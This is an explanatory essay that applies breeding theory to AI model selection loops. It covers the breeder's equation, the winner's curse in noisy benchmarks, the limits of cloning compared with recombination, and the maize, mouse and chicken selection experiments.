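# Whether repeated selection among AI model variants can go beyond the variation it starts with

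## What is selected, what is inherited, and what "beyond" can mean

To improve an AI model by repeated selection, developers make several versions of it, score each on a test, keep the best and build the next round of versions from that one. Animal and plant breeders work in much the same way, and much of the theory that applies to models comes from them. It is an open question whether repeated selection can produce a model better than any the developers had at the start, or whether it only finds the best of those.

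For example, a developer has one language model, a program that writes text and whose behaviour depends on a large file of numbers, its *weights*. She fine-tunes it eight times, each time training it a little further on a smaller set of examples in a slightly different way. She scores the eight fine-tunes on a test, deletes seven, copies the best one eight times, and scores the copies. Then she does it again. Each version is a *variant*. The eight that exist before any selection are the *starting population*, and each of them is a *founder*. The *best founder* is the one with the highest true score, which may not be the one that scored highest on the test.

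Whether the loop makes progress after its first round depends on whether she changes the copies before scoring them again, which this description leaves open.

### How variants arise and what the next round inherits

Variants of one model can arise in several ordinary ways. Two training runs on the same data produce different weights if they start from different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes random choices, such as the order of the examples. Developers also save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights partway through training, and a later checkpoint is not always better than an earlier one. Changing the data, or settings such as the size of each training step, can make larger differences. Developers can also merge two variants, usually by averaging their weights.

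Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Is Not Learning*, built a real loop of this sort for models that generate their own practice problems and train on their own answers. Each round starts from the current model and trains two branches from it. The researchers compare the finished branches, and sometimes intermediate checkpoints, with the current model on a set of screening questions. They give the winner some repair training, then compare it with the current model again on fresh questions. They replace the current model only if the winner scores higher, so a round can end with no change.

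The next round inherits mostly weights, but Yang and colleagues also carry forward an archive of worked solutions, so a branch can contribute without supplying the next model. When they trained a model on solutions from ten weaker donors, the solutions from eight of them still improved it. The only thing a variant cannot pass on is the part of its test score that came from luck.

### Three conditions for evolution

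The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard account of when selection changes a population in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and held that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. One of his cases is RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it. The enzyme occasionally makes mistakes, and some of the mutant molecules are copied faster than the original. With an inhibitor present, a resistant mutant doubled in 2.0 minutes and the original in 4.1.

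The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later clarified in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that the trait has to be heritable but reproductive success does not. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, average height rises, even if tall and short individuals do equally well a generation later. He also thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance, and he allows new variation to have a direction. Both points help in applying his account to AI models, because a developer chooses among the variants and training deliberately pushes them in some direction. He is less willing to count culling alone as evolution by natural selection. A developer who releases the best of eight fine-tunes has only culled; to complete the process, she has to build new variants from the one she chose.

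Two papers differ on whether AI models meet the conditions. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the scheme fairly directly. A trained model is the organism, benchmark performance is its fitness, and reproduction means fine-tuning, distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs) or training the next generation. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that selection is routine in AI, but heritable variation is not naturally present, and selection by itself makes a population more uniform.

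The two papers seem to consider different kinds of reproduction. Fine-tuning passes on most of a model but changes some of it, so it introduces variation. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a model that reproduces by copying its own weight file can replicate but cannot evolve, because the copy is exact.

The developer's first round meets all three conditions. Her fine-tunes differ, she keeps one because of its score, and its copies inherit everything. In the second round, inheritance is perfect but the eight copies are the same model, so any differences in their scores are noise and choosing among them changes nothing.

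### The breeder's equation

Breeders can calculate roughly what a round of selection will achieve. *Truncation selection* means ranking the population and breeding only from the top share of it. The *selection differential*, S, is the average measured score of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. *Heritability*, h², is the share of the measured differences that parents pass on. The expected change in the average from one generation to the next, the response R, is then

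R = h²S

which is the *breeder's equation*. It assumes, among other things, that offspring scores rise in a straight line with parent scores. Walsh and Lynch's textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* works through a trait with an average of 30 and a heritability of 0.3. Five chosen parents average 37, so S is 7 and the offspring should average 2.1 higher than the old population. If the better parents leave fewer offspring, the breeder has to weight the parents accordingly, and in the chapter's example S falls to 4.70 and the expected response to 1.41.

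S depends on how strictly the breeder selects and how much the population varies. For a normally distributed trait, breeding from the top 25% gives an S of 1.27 standard deviations, and breeding from the top 5% gives 2.06. Selecting the same fraction from a smaller population gives a slightly smaller S. In a draft textbook chapter, Walsh (2013) reports that the best of ten random draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for the top tenth of an infinite population.

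The scores below are invented to show how this applies to the developer's loop. A variant's true score is the average it would get over endless tests of the same kind.

| Fine-tune | True score | Luck on the test | Measured score | True score of the copy that replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | −4 | 54 | 56 |
| 2 | 56 | +6 | 62 | 56 |
| 3 | 52 | +2 | 54 | 56 |
| 4 | 50 | −6 | 44 | 56 |
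| 5 | 48 | +8 | 56 | 56 |
| 6 | 48 | −4 | 44 | 56 |
| 7 | 46 | −4 | 42 | 56 |
| 8 | 42 | +2 | 44 | 56 |
| Average | 50 | 0 | 50 | 56 |

Fine-tune 2 wins with 62, which is 12 above the average, so S is 12. True differences account for half of the variance in the measured scores and luck for the other half, which makes the heritability 0.5. The equation predicts a rise of 6, and the copies do average 56. (The numbers come out exactly because they are made up. With real scores the prediction holds only on average.)

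For exact copies, breeders use the broad-sense heritability, H², because a clone inherits its parent's whole genome, while sexual offspring benefit from only part of what made each parent good. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, one generation of selection therefore works at least as well on clones as on sexual offspring. Over several generations it should work far worse on clones, because selection among them quickly uses up the genetic variation and only mutation restores it. In lecture notes, Walsh (2016) describes the limiting case, where heritability is near zero and the response is therefore near zero, however strong the selection. The same happens in the developer's second round, where one copy may score 63 and another 49, and S may be as large as before, but R is still zero.

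She can raise the heritability of the first round by testing more carefully. If she averages four tests for each fine-tune, the variance due to luck falls to a quarter and heritability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But tests cost money. The same textbook chapter gives the example of a breeder who can afford 500 measurements and must keep 50 parents. If the breeder measures 500 individuals once each, the parents are the top tenth, and the selection intensity is 1.75 standard deviations. If the breeder measures 100 individuals five times each, the parents are the top half, and the intensity is only 0.79. More careful testing of the fine-tunes makes her more likely to pick the right founder, but it doesn't improve the fine-tunes themselves.

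The winner's score of 62 may also be too high. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so the winner's score is inflated on average even when each score is fair on its own. Yang and colleagues prove this for their loop, so they make the final comparison on fresh questions. They also measured a similar effect in two existing loops, Agent0 and R-Zero, which pick training answers according to how often the model produces them. When the researchers drew fresh responses, support for the chosen answers fell by 8.6 percentage points in Agent0 and 4.1 in R-Zero. Support for answers fixed beforehand hardly changed.

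### Three meanings of "beyond"

*Mean gain*, a rise in the population's average score, is the easiest of the three meanings of "beyond" to satisfy. It is the quantity in the breeder's equation. A developer whose population average has risen from 50 to 56 could fairly say that the population has gone beyond where it started.

*Gain over the best founder* is a stricter standard, which requires a descendant with a higher true score than every founder. The loop in the table fails this standard and ends below the best founder. Fine-tune 1 had the highest true score of the founders, 58, but it scored only 54 when tested, and the developer deleted it. With perfect testing, she would have kept it and the whole population would have ended at 58, the highest score possible without new variation.

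*Newly solved tasks* are tasks that a descendant solves but no founder solves within a stated number of attempts. The copies of fine-tune 2 have its weights and therefore its abilities, so they still can't solve a question that none of the eight founders could solve.

A loop can also satisfy one of the harder meanings and miss the other. If one fine-tune is good at algebra and another at geometry, a merged model that kept both strengths would beat either parent, perhaps by a wide margin, even if it solved no problem that both had failed. Or a descendant might solve one problem that no founder could but lose the ability to solve ten old ones, so its total score would fall. Yang and colleagues express the value of an update as the share of questions newly answered correctly minus the share newly answered wrongly, and a change in a benchmark total shows only the difference between these shares.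 They compare each update with the current model, though, which may miss questions that some discarded founder could answer.

### A model is a distribution over answers

A cow has one milk yield in a given year, but a language model does not have one answer to a given question. It writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each token at random from a probability distribution. In Hintze's notation, the probability of token v is

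p(v) = exp(z_v/τ) / Σ_w exp(z_w/τ)

where z_v is the number that the network computes for token v, the sum runs over all possible tokens w, and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the draws more or less varied. An exponential is never zero. So unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens, every possible answer has some probability, including the correct one. It may be an absurdly small probability: a solution of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, turns up about once in 10^46 attempts.

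A developer can therefore select among whole models, as in the loop above, or among one model's answers, by drawing many answers to each question and letting an automatic checker choose. Choosing among answers can greatly improve what the user sees, but it does not change the weights, so later models inherit the improvement only if someone trains on the chosen answers. One way to do this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on its own answers using scores from an automatic checker.

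The usual measure here is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A claim that a model solves new tasks after further training has to state how many attempts it was allowed per task. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, which gives it a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of about 87%, and further training raises its success rate per attempt to 60%. Someone who allows one attempt per problem will probably report a newly solved task, while someone who allows a hundred will probably report that the old model could already solve it.

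Both sides also need the same number of attempts. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a hundred tries give it about a 10% chance of success. Eight identical copies with a hundred tries each have about a 55% chance of solving it at least once, so a population of clones can appear to have learned something when it has only had more tries.

### Where new variation can come from

To do more than find a good founder, the loop needs a way to alter the copies. Merging combines the weights of several parents, like *recombination* in breeding. Random change, such as noise added to the weights, corresponds to *mutation*. Further training moves the weights in a direction set by the data or the checker. In search, a language model proposes changes to a program or an agent (a model together with the software that lets it act), and a test determines which changes to keep.

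*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares some of these possibilities in a mathematical model. If every lineage has a fixed behaviour, selection can only spread the lineages that already behave well, and this can take arbitrarily long when they are initially rare. If lineages can learn and pass on what they learn, adaptation no longer depends on the starting mix in this way. If they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, adaptation is faster still, provided the learning is effective enough. Behaviour in this model is a single number, the probability of choosing one of two actions, and the best value exists from the start. The result is therefore about speed, and it offers little if any evidence about abilities that no lineage in the population has.

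New variation does not necessarily improve a model. In Skill Self-Play, one of the loops that Yang and colleagues audited, 60 of 96 training updates failed to make the correct answers more likely, even though the researchers had verified the training tasks. Selection reduced the proportion of harmful updates. Across three loops, between 47% and 77% of all updates were harmful, but when the researchers accepted only updates that beat the current model on fresh questions, between 13% and 16% of the accepted updates were harmful.

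Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* accepts that selection alone makes nothing new, but argues that it can make new traits more likely to arise. The chapter therefore rejects the view that selection merely filters what mutation creates, which the botanist Hugo de Vries held more than a century ago when he called natural selection a sieve. Suppose a useful trait Y is one mutation away from X and many mutations away from anything else. While X is rare, the right mutation has almost no chance of occurring in an individual that has X. Once selection has made X common, the mutation can produce Y in many individuals. Similarly, if the developer gives each of her eight copies a new fine-tuning run before the next test, she has eight tries at improving on a model that scores 56, where before she had one.

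## Theory: selection with no new variation

If every offspring is an exact copy of its parent, every model in later rounds has the weights of some founder. Selection can remove a founder's weights from the population but can't add new ones, so the best true score never rises and the average can't exceed it. Of the three meanings of "beyond", a loop like this can achieve only a mean gain.

The loop also eventually eliminates all differences between the models. If no copy of a founder is chosen as a parent in a round, that founder is lost from the population, and in a population of limited size this keeps happening until only one founder's copies remain. One founder would take over even if the developer chose parents by lottery instead of selecting them, but it would be a random one. The developer could restore a lost founder from a backup, but this would not add any variant that wasn't there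 at the start.

### Which founder takes over

In *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population* (2024), the population geneticists Barton and Sachdeva work out how far selection can go among N asexual individuals with no mutation or recombination. Each founder has a log fitness, z, drawn at random from a distribution with mean zero and variance V₀. Each of the N offspring in the next generation has one parent, drawn at random with probability proportional to the parent's e^z. An individual with z = 0.01 therefore leaves about 1% more offspring, on average, than one with z = 0. Eventually the whole population descends from one founder, and the total gain in average log fitness is that founder's z.

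In large populations the outcome depends only on N√V₀, the population size times the standard deviation of log fitness. Chance alone takes about N generations to wipe out the differences between individuals, while selection takes about 1/√V₀ generations to establish the descendants of a very fit founder. N√V₀ is the ratio of these two times, so chance acts faster when it is far below 1 and selection acts faster when it is far above 1.

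Under weak selection, the average rises each generation by the current variance, and chance removes a fraction 1/N of that variance each time. The expected total gain is

V₀ + V₀(1 − 1/N) + V₀(1 − 1/N)² + … = NV₀

or N√V₀ in units of the founders' standard deviation, the same limit that Alan Robertson derived for sexual populations in 1960. If N√V₀ is 0.1, the population gains a tenth of a standard deviation on average. But the founder that takes over is close to a random pick, so the results of separate runs differ about as much as the founders did. With normally distributed fitness, about 46% of such populations would end up below the average they started from. Weak selection doesn't guarantee even a mean gain.

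Under strong selection and normally distributed fitness, the expected gain in standard deviations is roughly

√(2 ln(1.15 N√V₀))

which grows very slowly. In simulations with 40,000 individuals, the winner averaged 2.14 standard deviations above the mean when N√V₀ was 10, 3.08 when it was 100 and 3.73 when it was 1,000. (Barton and Sachdeva describe this range in words as 2 to 3 standard deviations, which is a little low for the upper end.) The shape of the distribution matters too. With a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme individuals than a normal one, the three averages were 2.84, 4.84 and 6.55, and the results varied more from run to run.

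The winner is usually not the best founder. The best of 40,000 normal draws lies about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so at N√V₀ = 10 the typical winner has only half of the best founder's advantage. Every founder starts as a single copy, so even a good one can easily die out by chance. A founder with z = 0.01 has 1.01 offspring on average, but about 36% of the time it has none. Its descendants run the same risk each generation until there are enough of them that chance is unlikely to eliminate them all. Barton and Sachdeva put the chance of surviving this early phase at about 2z.

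One of their simulated populations had 100,000 individuals and a standard deviation in fitness of 0.001. The best founder in such a population is typically about 0.44% fitter than average, and its line dies out more than 99 times in 100. The founder that won was 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. Steady growth would have given it 27 copies by generation 1,000, but it had 569, because a line that survives the early generations has usually been lucky in them. It took over completely by about generation 17,000.

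The developer in the earlier example gives all eight places to the top scorer, so she loses the best founder only if another one happens to score higher on her test.

### The best of many variants

With a perfect test, the only way to get a better result from selection is to start with more founders or more varied ones.

The expected value of the largest of n normal draws has no exact formula, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page comparing ways to compute it. It is always below √(2 ln n) standard deviations. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer approximation of (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for any n from 2 to 100 million. This grows very slowly with n because it depends on the logarithm of a logarithm. The last column below assumes that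 the variants' true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Number of variants | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 72.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 76.5% |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 82.9% |

Going from 100 fine-tunes to 1,000 takes ten times as much training and raises the expected best score by 1.5 points. Doubling the number from 8 to 16 raises the expected best from 1.42 to 1.77 standard deviations above the average, about a quarter more. If a developer could instead make eight fine-tunes whose scores varied twice as much around the same average, the expected lead of the best one would double. So a developer who relies on selection alone should probably try to make variants differ more before making more of them, though variants that differ more may also be worse on average.

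The table is based on a normal distribution, and its last row shouldn't be taken seriously as a forecast about models. If a training method occasionally produces an exceptional model, making many variants helps more than the table suggests, as it did in Barton and Sachdeva's Laplace case.

### What a noisy test does to the winner

Now let the test be realistic. The developer has eight checkpoints whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points around 70%, and she gives each one 200 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 70% gets 140 right on average, but its score varies with the luck of the questions, with a standard deviation of

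√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

Luck adds more spread to the scores (a standard deviation of 3.24 points) than true differences between the checkpoints do (2 points). Together they give the measured scores a standard deviation of √(2² + 3.24²) = 3.8 points, so the top score should be about 1.42 × 3.8 = 5.4 points above the average. Heritability is 4/14.5, or 0.28, so by the breeder's equation the winner's true lead is only about 1.5 points. On a new test, its score will tend to drop by the other 3.9 points. This drop, called *regression to the mean*, happens even though the model has not changed.

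If she retests all eight checkpoints on fresh questions and combines the results, the measured lead shrinks and the true lead grows:

| Questions per checkpoint | Winner's expected measured lead | Winner's expected true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 800 | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| No limit | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |

The 2.8 points in the last row are the best founder's lead, but she often won't find that founder. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the top scorer among eight is the true best half of the time if measured and true scores have a correlation of about 0.75. With 200 questions the correlation is 0.53, and she would need nearly 700 to reach 0.75. With a hundred checkpoints, the same success rate requires a correlation of 0.91.

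Another round of selection among eight copies of the winner doesn't improve accuracy, though the top copy should still score about 4.6 points above their average by chance. Over nine such rounds with new questions each time, the highest score will probably reach about 79%, while every model's true accuracy stays near 71.5%.

These figures are based on independent errors across the eight checkpoints. If all eight are tested on the same questions, an easy set raises all their scores, and this shared error cancels when she compares them with each other. If half of the error variance is shared, the winner's measured lead is 4.3 points and its true lead is 1.9, so using the same test for all eight is better for ranking them. The shared error doesn't cancel when she compares the winner's score with one from a different test.

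*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the same effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each round, a model writes four new versions of its instruction, scores them on a small set of questions and keeps the best if it beats the current one. The rewrites add new variation, and each round inherits text rather than weights, as the developer's copies do, but the testing problem is the same. With 16 questions, the top rewrite's true lead over its round's average was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. In a pre-registered study that reused the same questions every round, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

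Hu and Tang also prove that selection can lower performance. If all the rewrites in a round are equally good, and all slightly worse than the current instruction, a loop that keeps any apparent improvement will sometimes accept one by luck, even if it tests on fresh questions every time. True performance then falls with each acceptance, while the log records a gain. Exact copies don't carry this risk, because a copy can't be worse than its parent. These mistakes become more frequent with more rewrites per round and rarer with more test questions. In the experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction, so the conditions for such mistakes are plausible.

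A public leaderboard selects in the same way when readers look only at the top. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, when it listed 173 entries. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and an estimated 0.9 points of that score came from luck. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and most estimates were much smaller than the 3.9 points in the checkpoint example. SWE-bench Verified has more questions than that example, and its entries, which come from many developers, probably differ more than eight checkpoints of one model.

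### Selecting among answers

The argument so far applies to whole models with fixed weights. When selection acts on one model's answers, the starting population is every answer the model could give, including many that nobody has seen.

Let p₀(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and let w(x) be the weight that selection puts on that answer. One round multiplies each probability by its weight and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After t rounds,

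p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) w(x)^t

Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post on selection and information theory, notes that a round of this selection is an update by Bayes' theorem. The old probabilities are the prior, and the weights divided by their average are the likelihood ratio, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

Retraining a model on answers chosen from its own output follows this formula under ideal conditions. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, consider an image generator that shows a user K pictures. The user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the picture's reward, and the next model trains only on the picks. If K is very large, w(x) is e^r. Selection is weaker when K is small, because one round can multiply a picture's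 probability by at most K. With four pictures, as in many services, a picture that starts with a probability of one in a million needs at least ten rounds to become common.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The gains stop when the variance reaches zero, much as in the breeder's equation. If the top reward has some probability at the start, the model ends up producing only top-reward pictures, in the same relative proportions as the first model. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025), a later analysis that allows for differences between users, needs the same starting condition. The model loses variety along the way, and *SIFR* (2026) names this loss as one of two reasons repeated fine-tuning on rewards fails in practice.

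The formula also covers an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method trains a model to earn a high reward but applies a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. Ferbach and colleagues show that, for very large K, t rounds of picking and retraining give the same model as solving this training problem exactly with β = 1/t. In theory, then, this kind of reinforcement learning can't produce an answer whose starting probability was zero either.

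A language model that samples from its full distribution gives no answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the correct answer to a problem starts at one in a million, and each round of selection gives it twice the weight of every other answer, doubling its odds. After 10 rounds the model gives it about once in a thousand attempts, and after 20 rounds about half the time, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A hundred attempts would have had only a 0.01% chance of including it at the start, so a test that allows a hundred attempts would count the problem as newly solved. If the same happens on many problems, the model will also score higher than the starting model. Selection can therefore produce answers that no one observed at the start, but only by raising the probability of answers the starting model could already give.

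The calculation assumes an infinite number of samples. A developer who draws 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of seeing the correct one at all. If it does appear, it is in the same position as one of Barton and Sachdeva's founders, although with a much larger advantage. It leaves an average of two offspring per round, and its line survives about 80% of the time. Overall, the developer would succeed less than once in a thousand tries on average. If the correct answer is absent from the first batch, a next model that reproduced only the chosen answers would never give it.

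She could protect rare answers by mixing answers from the original model into every round, as the loops in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) do with a fixed reference distribution. This slows selection greatly. If half of each round's training data comes from the original model, the one-in-a-million answer's share grows by 0.5 in a million per round instead of doubling, and reaches about 11 in a million after 20 rounds.

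Real training departs from the formula in another way, which may matter more. Training a network on a thousand answers also changes the probabilities of other answers, because the same weights produce all of them. The change could make the correct answer more or less likely. Here, this counts as new variation, which the reweighting formula does not include.

### The cost of a choice in information

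Selection among answers takes 20 rounds in the example because the correct answer starts out so rare. Information theory puts a number on this. For a type that starts at frequency p₀ and ends up as the whole population, the cost is

−ln p₀ nats,

where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. One in a million costs 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits, and 19.9 doublings are what it takes to get from one in a million to one.

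Fruit of Preterition traces the result to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1957 added up the fitness a population loses while a better type spreads. If carriers of the better type have a small advantage s and make up a fraction p of the population, average fitness is about s(1 − p) below what it would be if everyone were a carrier. Selection raises p by about sp(1 − p) per generation, so the loss per unit increase in p is 1/p. Adding this up from the starting fraction p₀ to 1 gives −ln p₀. The total doesn't depend on s because stronger selection loses more fitness per generation but takes fewer generations.

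When a developer selects one of eight fine-tunes present in equal numbers, the first round of selection adds ln 8, or 2.08 nats (3 bits), of information to the population. A second round adds none, because the winner's frequency is already 1 and −ln 1 is zero. Under weak selection, one round adds information equal to about half the variance of log fitness, which is also zero for identical copies.

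In a small population, part of the information gets lost. Selection may favour a frequency of 30% for some type, but the next generation is a random sample and may contain 26% or 35%. Fruit of Preterition treats this as a noisy communication channel from the environment to the population, and estimates its capacity at

½ ln(1 + N × variance of log fitness) nats per generation,

where N is the effective size of the population. The developer's test luck is a separate kind of noise in this account, because it enters when she reads the scores and would be there even if copying involved no chance at all. With 1,000 individuals and a standard deviation of 0.1 in log fitness, the capacity is 1.2 nats. A type that starts as a single copy costs 6.9 nats, so it would need at least six generations to take over.

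The post describes its formula as involving "a bit of duct tape". The formula replaces the random sampling of offspring with a normal distribution, which works for types of middling frequency but fails for very rare ones. A type with a single copy is as rare as possible, so the estimate of six generations is rough, and the formula is of little use for the early phase in which Barton and Sachdeva's best founder usually dies out.

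## Breeding theory and experiments: what recombination and mutation add

Breeders have many times produced descendants that surpass their best founders, sometimes starting with only a few dozen animals. Copying alone could not have done this, but a calf inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so every generation contains new combinations. This reshuffling of existing genes is called recombination. Mutation adds new genes, but more slowly. Much of what biologists know about its contribution comes from selecting among plants or animals that were nearly identical at the start.

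### How recombination leaves the founders' range

Suppose that 100 genes affect a trait by equal amounts. Each gene has a good version and a poor version, equally common among the founders, and every animal carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent. An animal's score is the number of good copies it carries, from 0 to 200. The average is 100, and the standard deviation is

√(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1.

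The best possible animal scores 200, which is 100/√50 = √200, or about 14, standard deviations above the mean.

The chance that a founder is the perfect animal is about 1 in 10^60. The best of 1,000 founders will typically score about 123, and the best of ten billion only about 145. If offspring were exact copies, no descendant could score higher than the best founder. But the founders together carry the good version of every gene, which is all the perfect animal needs.

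Suppose a breeder crosses two founders that score 123 each. Wherever a parent has one good copy and one poor copy of a gene, each calf gets one or the other at random. The calves therefore average 123, like their parents, with a standard deviation of about 5. The best of ten calves will probably score about 130.

The same thing happens across a whole population. Say the breeder keeps the top fifth each generation, and non-genetic differences account for half of the variance in the founders' measured scores. By the breeder's equation, the first round of selection raises the average by 7. After four rounds the average is about 128, higher than the best of 1,000 founders, and after seven it is about 147, higher than the best of ten billion. (A real population would be somewhat slower, partly because chance eliminates some good versions.)

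This process can satisfy all three meanings of "beyond". If a task requires a score of 140, fewer than one founder in 100 million can do it, but after six rounds about half of the population can. Progress slows as the good versions become common, because the animals differ less. If p is the proportion of good copies, the genetic variance is 200p(1 − p). At an average score of 180, a round of selection adds only about 3 points, and at 200 it adds nothing, because every animal has two good copies of every gene.

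The example assumes that a good version of a gene helps by the same amount whatever the animal's other genes are. If some versions are good only in particular combinations, recombination breaks up these combinations as well as making new ones, and progress is less certain. In practice, the simple assumption often works well enough. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, reviews the standard model, which assumes infinitely many genes with infinitely small effects. He calls it practical but biologically unrealistic. It fitted one mouse experiment excellently through a four-fold change in body fatness, but fitted another, on feed intake, rather poorly. Assuming a large number of genes is realistic for many traits. When Hill wrote, almost 50 stretches of DNA were known to affect human height, and together they explained only about 5% of its genetic variation.

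### Robertson's limit

Breeders usually work with few parents, so some good gene versions disappear by chance before selection can make them common. Alan Robertson calculated in 1960 that, if selection on each gene is weak, a population can gain at most about 2N times what it gained in the first generation. N is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate. It is usually smaller than the number of breeding animals, because some leave many more offspring than others. N animals in the idealised population carry 2N copies of each gene, and chance removes about 1/(2N) of the genetic variance each generation. Under weak selection, the response shrinks at the same rate, so the gains add up as they do in Barton and Sachdeva's weakly selected asexual populations.

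In the 100-gene example, the first round gains about one genetic standard deviation, so an effective size of 5 would limit the total gain to about 10 of the 14 standard deviations available. With an effective size of 46, Robertson's limit would be 92, far more than the founders' genes could provide, so the population would run out of poor gene versions to replace before reaching it.

The limit also implies that stricter selection can reduce the long-run gain. If a breeder with 100 animals keeps the top tenth instead of the top half, the first generation's gain is more than twice as large. But the long-run limit depends on the first gain times the number of parents, and with 10 parents instead of 50, it is less than half as high. A developer who keeps only one variant per round is at the extreme of this trade-off, getting the largest immediate gain but discarding everything useful in the other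 seven.

### Experiments with varied founders

The longest of these experiments began in 1896 with a single population of maize in Illinois. Its grain contained 8–12% protein and 4–6% oil. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports that 100 generations of selection produced lines with 32% or 4% protein, and others with 20% or 1% oil. *The Effects of Selection* (1915), an early notice, puts the original protein content at 10.9% and reports that up to seventeen years of selection raised it to 14.83% in one strain and lowered it to 7.71% in another.

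*Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* points out that the breeders brought in no outside plants during more than 100 cycles. The high lines kept improving, but the low lines stopped when protein reached a physiological limit and oil fell too low for the breeders to measure differences. Both low lines still had genetic variation. When the breeders reversed selection in low lines at generation 48, oil and protein rose again quickly. *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* gives 15% protein for the reversed low strain, well above the original 10.9%, despite the 48 generations of selection for low protein. Maize's wild ancestor, teosinte, contains about 30% protein, roughly as much as the high strain, so the high strain may not have exceeded its distant ancestors even though it has gone far beyond its founders.

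Repeated selection can produce large gains from a small number of founders. *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations* reports that maize breeders who started from a cross of 12 inbred lines raised oil content from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 cycles.

Over 100 generations, some of the gain could have come from new mutations. They are a less likely explanation in a shorter experiment on mice, which also has much better records. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* (Castro, Yancoskie and colleagues, 2019) describes two lines of mice, each started with 14 pairs from a genetically diverse commercial stock. Each generation, the researchers bred from the 15–20% with the longest shinbones for their body size. After 20 generations the shinbones were about 13% longer in both lines, and the averages had risen by 5.27 and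 4.81 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, fewer than one mouse in a million is that far above the mean. Each line had only 28 founders, so the average descendant almost certainly beat the best founder. A control line with randomly chosen parents showed no change in either direction.

Castro and colleagues attribute this response almost entirely to variation that the founders already had. They estimate an effective population size (N) of 46 and, citing Robertson, place the limit at about 2N generations, or around 90. The population would reach Robertson's total in that time if it kept gaining at its initial speed. Because the gains shrink, it would have made only about a fifth of the total by generation 20 and about 63% by generation 92. The number of variable sites in the mice's DNA fell from 6.7 million to 5.8 million in 17 generations, about as much as chance alone predicts.

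Chance also affected which genes changed under selection in each line. Castro and colleagues found eight DNA regions with strong signs of selection. The founders of both lines had the useful versions of all eight, but six of those versions became much more common in only one line. Crossing the two lines would probably produce some animals better than those in either line.

A chicken experiment in Virginia provides the best measurement of how much the founders contributed. It began in 1957 with a cross between seven partially inbred lines, and each year the breeders select one line for high weight at 56 days and another for low weight. By generation 40 the two lines averaged 1,412 g and 170 g, and by generation 57 the high line was 16 times as heavy as the low one. For *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* (2015), Sheng, Pettersson and colleagues crossed the two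 lines, bred their offspring for 15 generations, and tested 99 DNA regions where all the high birds had one version and all the low birds had another. New mutations rarely produce this pattern, so most of these versions probably came from the founders.

Sixteen regions affected weight, by an average of 16.9 g per copy. Two copies of each account for 542 g of the 1,242 g difference between the lines, or 44%, and Sheng and colleagues conclude that the founders' variation explains at least 40%. This figure depends on a lenient statistical test, under which about one in five of the regions may be a false positive. A stricter test leaves eight regions and 20% of the difference. But the method misses founder versions with very small effects, so the unexplained part is not necessarily due to mutation.

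In two of the 16 regions, the low line had the version for higher weight. After 40 generations of selection for size, the high line had lost useful genes that the low line, whose birds weighed an eighth as much, still carried.

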